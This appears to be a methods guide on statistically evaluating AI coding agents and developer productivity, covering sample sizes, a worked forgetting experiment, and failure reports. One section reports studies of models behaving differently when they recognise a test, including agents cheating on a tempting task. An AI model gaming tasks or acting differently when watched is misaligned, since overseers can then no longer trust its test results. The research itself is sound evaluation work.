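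Some agents need more test runs than others because their results vary more. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, Claude Opus 4.8's grades varied about six times as much between runs as Claude Fable 5's. These estimates come from only three runs per model, but they suggest that a small pilot is worthwhile before choosing the number of runs.

Getting one good result takes far fewer runs than finding out which agent is better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agent-model combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling them apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. But keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, reliably produced a better program than a single attempt.

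To detect a change, a team needs results from before it happened. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to collect them using only a few tasks from a published benchmark. The method gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, and it fixes the tasks and scoring rules before the first comparison. The choice of tasks matters because only 22 of the benchmark's 113 tasks reliably tracked an agent's overall score in single runs. The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard, so that an agent's score has room to rise or fall.

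Conn used the method to revise a set of instructions for an agent, and 13 rounds of testing cost $27.86 in total. The final instructions made the agent 58% cheaper to run, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's score also rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. A small set of tasks is therefore reliable only for detecting large changes.

Anthropic found the harmful limit on message length by removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. According to Anthropic, the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Adding it to an otherwise empty prompt might have shown no effect, so it is safer to remove parts from the full product than to test each part alone. A result may also apply to only one model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which a harness's planning step made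 weaker models more accurate but mainly made stronger models cheaper to run.

Programmers can run a randomised trial on themselves. They write down a task, estimate how long it will take, and only then toss a coin to decide whether to use AI. The recorded time should run until the change is merged and include any corrections that reviewers ask for. The numbers of tasks in the table are based on the assumption that one person's tasks vary as much as those in METR's 2025 trial. If so, a programmer could check within a month or two whether AI doubles their speed, but probably not whether it makes them 20% faster. Someone who runs several agents at once can toss the coin for each day and compare how much planned work they finish, though this takes longer because each day counts as only one result.

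### A worked example: forgetting after a break

Suppose a user reports that taking a break makes an assistant forget earlier decisions. A tester can check this by comparing sessions that are identical except that some include an idle hour.

The tester prepares a small billing program and a script that sends the user's messages to the agent. The first message gives the team's convention of storing money as whole cents and ending the name of every such field with `_minor`. The next two messages request unrelated work. The script then waits either one minute or 65 minutes, in random order, before requesting a refund feature, which needs a new field for an amount of money. A second script checks the resulting code. The agent passes if the new field holds a whole number and its name ends with `_minor`.

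The tester should first run a few sessions without the decision, to confirm that the agent doesn't choose that ending anyway. The ending must not appear in the project's files, and the agent must not save the decision in a file before the break, because it could then look the decision up. As with the planted defects in OverclaimBench, the tester knows the right answer in advance, so nobody has to judge whether the agent seemed forgetful.

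The next step is to calculate the number of runs. If p1 and p2 are the expected pass rates in the two groups, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

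If the agent keeps to the decision in 95% of sessions without a break and 70% of sessions with one, the test needs n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.21) / 0.0625 = 32.3, or 33 sessions per group. A computer can run ten sessions at a time, so all 66 would fit into a day, and the tester would spend most of it waiting.

The formula is an approximation and tends to slightly underestimate the number of runs needed. For pass rates of 59.5% and 78.6%, it gives 88 runs per group, while the statistical software used for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gave 92. A careful tester might therefore run 40 sessions per group instead of 33.

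Suppose the agent passes 31 of 33 sessions without a break and 23 of 33 with one. The pass rate is 24 percentage points lower with a break, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 42 points. This is good evidence that breaks cause forgetting in this setup, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

The test would need far more sessions if the user had said only that the assistant had become forgetful. If 5% of ordinary sessions include a long break, a 25-point drop in the pass rate for those sessions lowers the overall pass rate by only 1.25 points, which is much harder to detect.

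| Comparison | Pass rates | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without and with an idle hour | 95% and 70% | 33 |
| All sessions before and after the fault appeared | 95% and 93.75% | About 5,300 |
| A small fault that affects every session | 70% and 67% | About 3,760 |

MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code uses 50 runs. At that rate, 5,300 runs would take more than three months. With the user's remark about breaks, the test needs about 160 times fewer runs. Details about when a fault occurs can therefore be more useful than a confident opinion about how bad it is. But the remark has to be right. If the real trigger were closing the laptop, a script that leaves the session open for an hour would not reproduce the fault.

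If a fault lowers the pass rate from 70% to 67% in every kind of session, details about the session can't help a tester detect it. The tester needs thousands of runs, or tasks on which the fault lowers the pass rate more.

The experiment would also need changes to detect the caching bug that affected Claude Code in spring 2026. That bug kept deleting the agent's reasoning but not the user's messages, so the agent would still have had the decision about field names. To catch the bug, the tester would need to have the agent work out part of the problem itself before the break, and then continue the session for several messages. The script could count how often the agent rereads unchanged files or repeats a command.

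### Common mistakes

Runs of the same task are not independent, so repeating one task many times can't replace testing many different tasks. The 66 sessions above would show whether the agent forgets one decision about field names, but it might remember other decisions better. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* ran each comparison 13 times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 468 pairs of runs per model. Results for the same task were so similar that, in the worst case, they were worth only about 38 independent pairs. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) notes that treating every attempt as independent typically makes confidence intervals about 1.5 times too narrow.

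Repeating tests on the same harness soon adds little. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 separate attempts by models to improve their own harness, enough to detect an average gain of about 6.4 points or more. Its planning estimate is that testing each harness an unlimited number of times would lower that threshold only to about 5.9 points. Detecting smaller gains would have required more separate attempts.

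AI judges can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose 5% of sessions contain a failure, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good sessions. It will flag 9.25% of all sessions, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

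Here that is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives the correct 5%. To learn the judge's error rates, people have to label a random sample of sessions, including some that the judge didn't flag. When comparing two tools, they should label sessions from both, because the judge may miss more failures by the tool that writes more convincing reports.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and misstating the test's purpose made them worse.

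The effect may depend on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

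Recent models often recognise a test because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Testers can reduce the chance of this by using a real project and ordinary wording. In the forgetting experiment, for example, introducing the decision with "remember this, it's important" could reveal the test. OpenAI starts its tests from real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would continue them.

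A tool may change during the study even if the tester pins the version of the harness, because the provider can still change the model or the servers behind it. If a tester runs all of tool A's tasks on Monday and all of tool B's on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday will look like a weakness of tool B. Mixing the runs in random order spreads such faults over both tools. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this when comparing agents, but their comparison of a larger and a smaller model used runs from successive days, so a change at the provider could have affected it.

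Wilson (2026), in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, calls comparing volunteers with non-volunteers the most common design flaw in industry reports on AI and productivity. He cites a two-year study in which developers who used GitHub Copilot had been more active than their colleagues before they got it. A comparison of the two groups would have attributed that earlier difference to Copilot.

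Comparing a team with its own past avoids this problem, but other changes over the same period can also affect the result. In Wilson's example, a team ships faster six months after adopting AI, but it has also hired twelve engineers, rebuilt its testing system and changed its cloud provider. He also warns that people work harder with a new tool for the first few weeks, so a four-week study measures only that early effect. Random assignment solves the earlier problem and accounts for the other changes, but only a longer study can show whether the effect lasts.

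### Six ways to measure productivity

METR's second productivity trial had problems because developers didn't want to work without AI, so METR listed six alternatives. Three are experiments, and the others are observational data, questionnaires and evaluations of agents working alone.

With shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay, METR could persuade more developers to take part and submit all their tasks. Such experiments are probably the best way to estimate the total effect of AI on normal work. But a short trial can't measure problems that appear months later, and the cost rises as AI improves, because METR has to pay people for the extra hours they spend working without AI.

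In a fixed-task experiment, such as METR's comparison of two Claude models, everyone does the same job. Counting only the hours participants actively work avoids having to time them while they wait for an agent. The design is very good for comparing tools, but it provides weaker evidence about everyday work because the result may depend on the chosen task and the participants don't have years of experience with the code.

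A developer-level experiment assigns each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants can then run several agents at once, and they can't withhold particular tasks. However, METR expects even more AI enthusiasts to refuse to join, and differences between developers make the results less precise. If a typical developer is 1.6 times as fast or as slow as the average, a trial with eight people in each group could reliably detect an effect only if AI doubled their speed. METR's first trial was just as small, but it compared each developer with themselves.

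Observational data are plentiful and come from real work, but measuring a speedup from them requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. In February, METR (2026) had a language model make this estimate for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as rough upper limits, partly because people choose to use AI where it helps most and sometimes use it for work they would otherwise skip. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the model against, and the model's estimate was higher in most cases.

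Epoch AI adapted the method to public pull requests for Codex, which makes it usable without private transcripts, but it had no reliable record of hours worked to check its estimates against. Chen and Stratton avoided such estimates by comparing companies that adopted AI at different times. Their approach can show what happened to a company's output, but not whether a particular developer became faster. Outsiders also depend on companies for the best data, and companies may not let them publish it, as METR found at Anthropic.

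Questionnaires are cheap and can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether a project was worth doing. Their main weakness is that people struggle to imagine a month without AI. In METR's (2026) survey, two questions about the value of people's work should have produced equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of developers. This might reduce bias, but it has not been tested against measured output.

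Evaluations of agents working alone are the easiest to repeat, and they don't require anyone to work without AI. But because no person takes part, they can't show how much time someone saves by working with an agent. They are also becoming harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR wants to track are getting harder to measure as models improve.

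For a company choosing between two agents, a fixed-task experiment on its own code is probably the best of the six. A company that wants to know whether AI helps at all would learn more from a short trial with random assignment, followed by several months of records on finished projects and repairs.

### What a useful failure report contains

Most users will never run an experiment, but a good report can save someone else weeks of work. It should include:

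- the exact request, what the user expected, and what the agent did
- the agent's final message and the session record, with passwords and private data removed
- the versions of the harness and the model, the effort setting, the operating system, the rule files and any connected tools
- the date, time and time zone, and the session's identification number if there is one
- what came before the failure, such as a break, a summary of the conversation, an update or a change of model
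- the number of attempts, including those that went well
- whether the failure also happens in a new session and in a small project that others can download
- the user's guess about the cause, kept separate from the description of what happened

"Claude has been useless since Tuesday" gives an engineer almost nothing to test. The user could more usefully report, "Since Tuesday's update, the agent has ignored our agreed field names in 6 of the 8 sessions I resumed after lunch, and in none of the 9 I finished without a break." If breaks made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling in the resumed sessions would be about 1 in 440. The user noticed the pattern before counting, so the engineer should still check it with new sessions, but the report specifies the outcome to measure and the two groups to compare.
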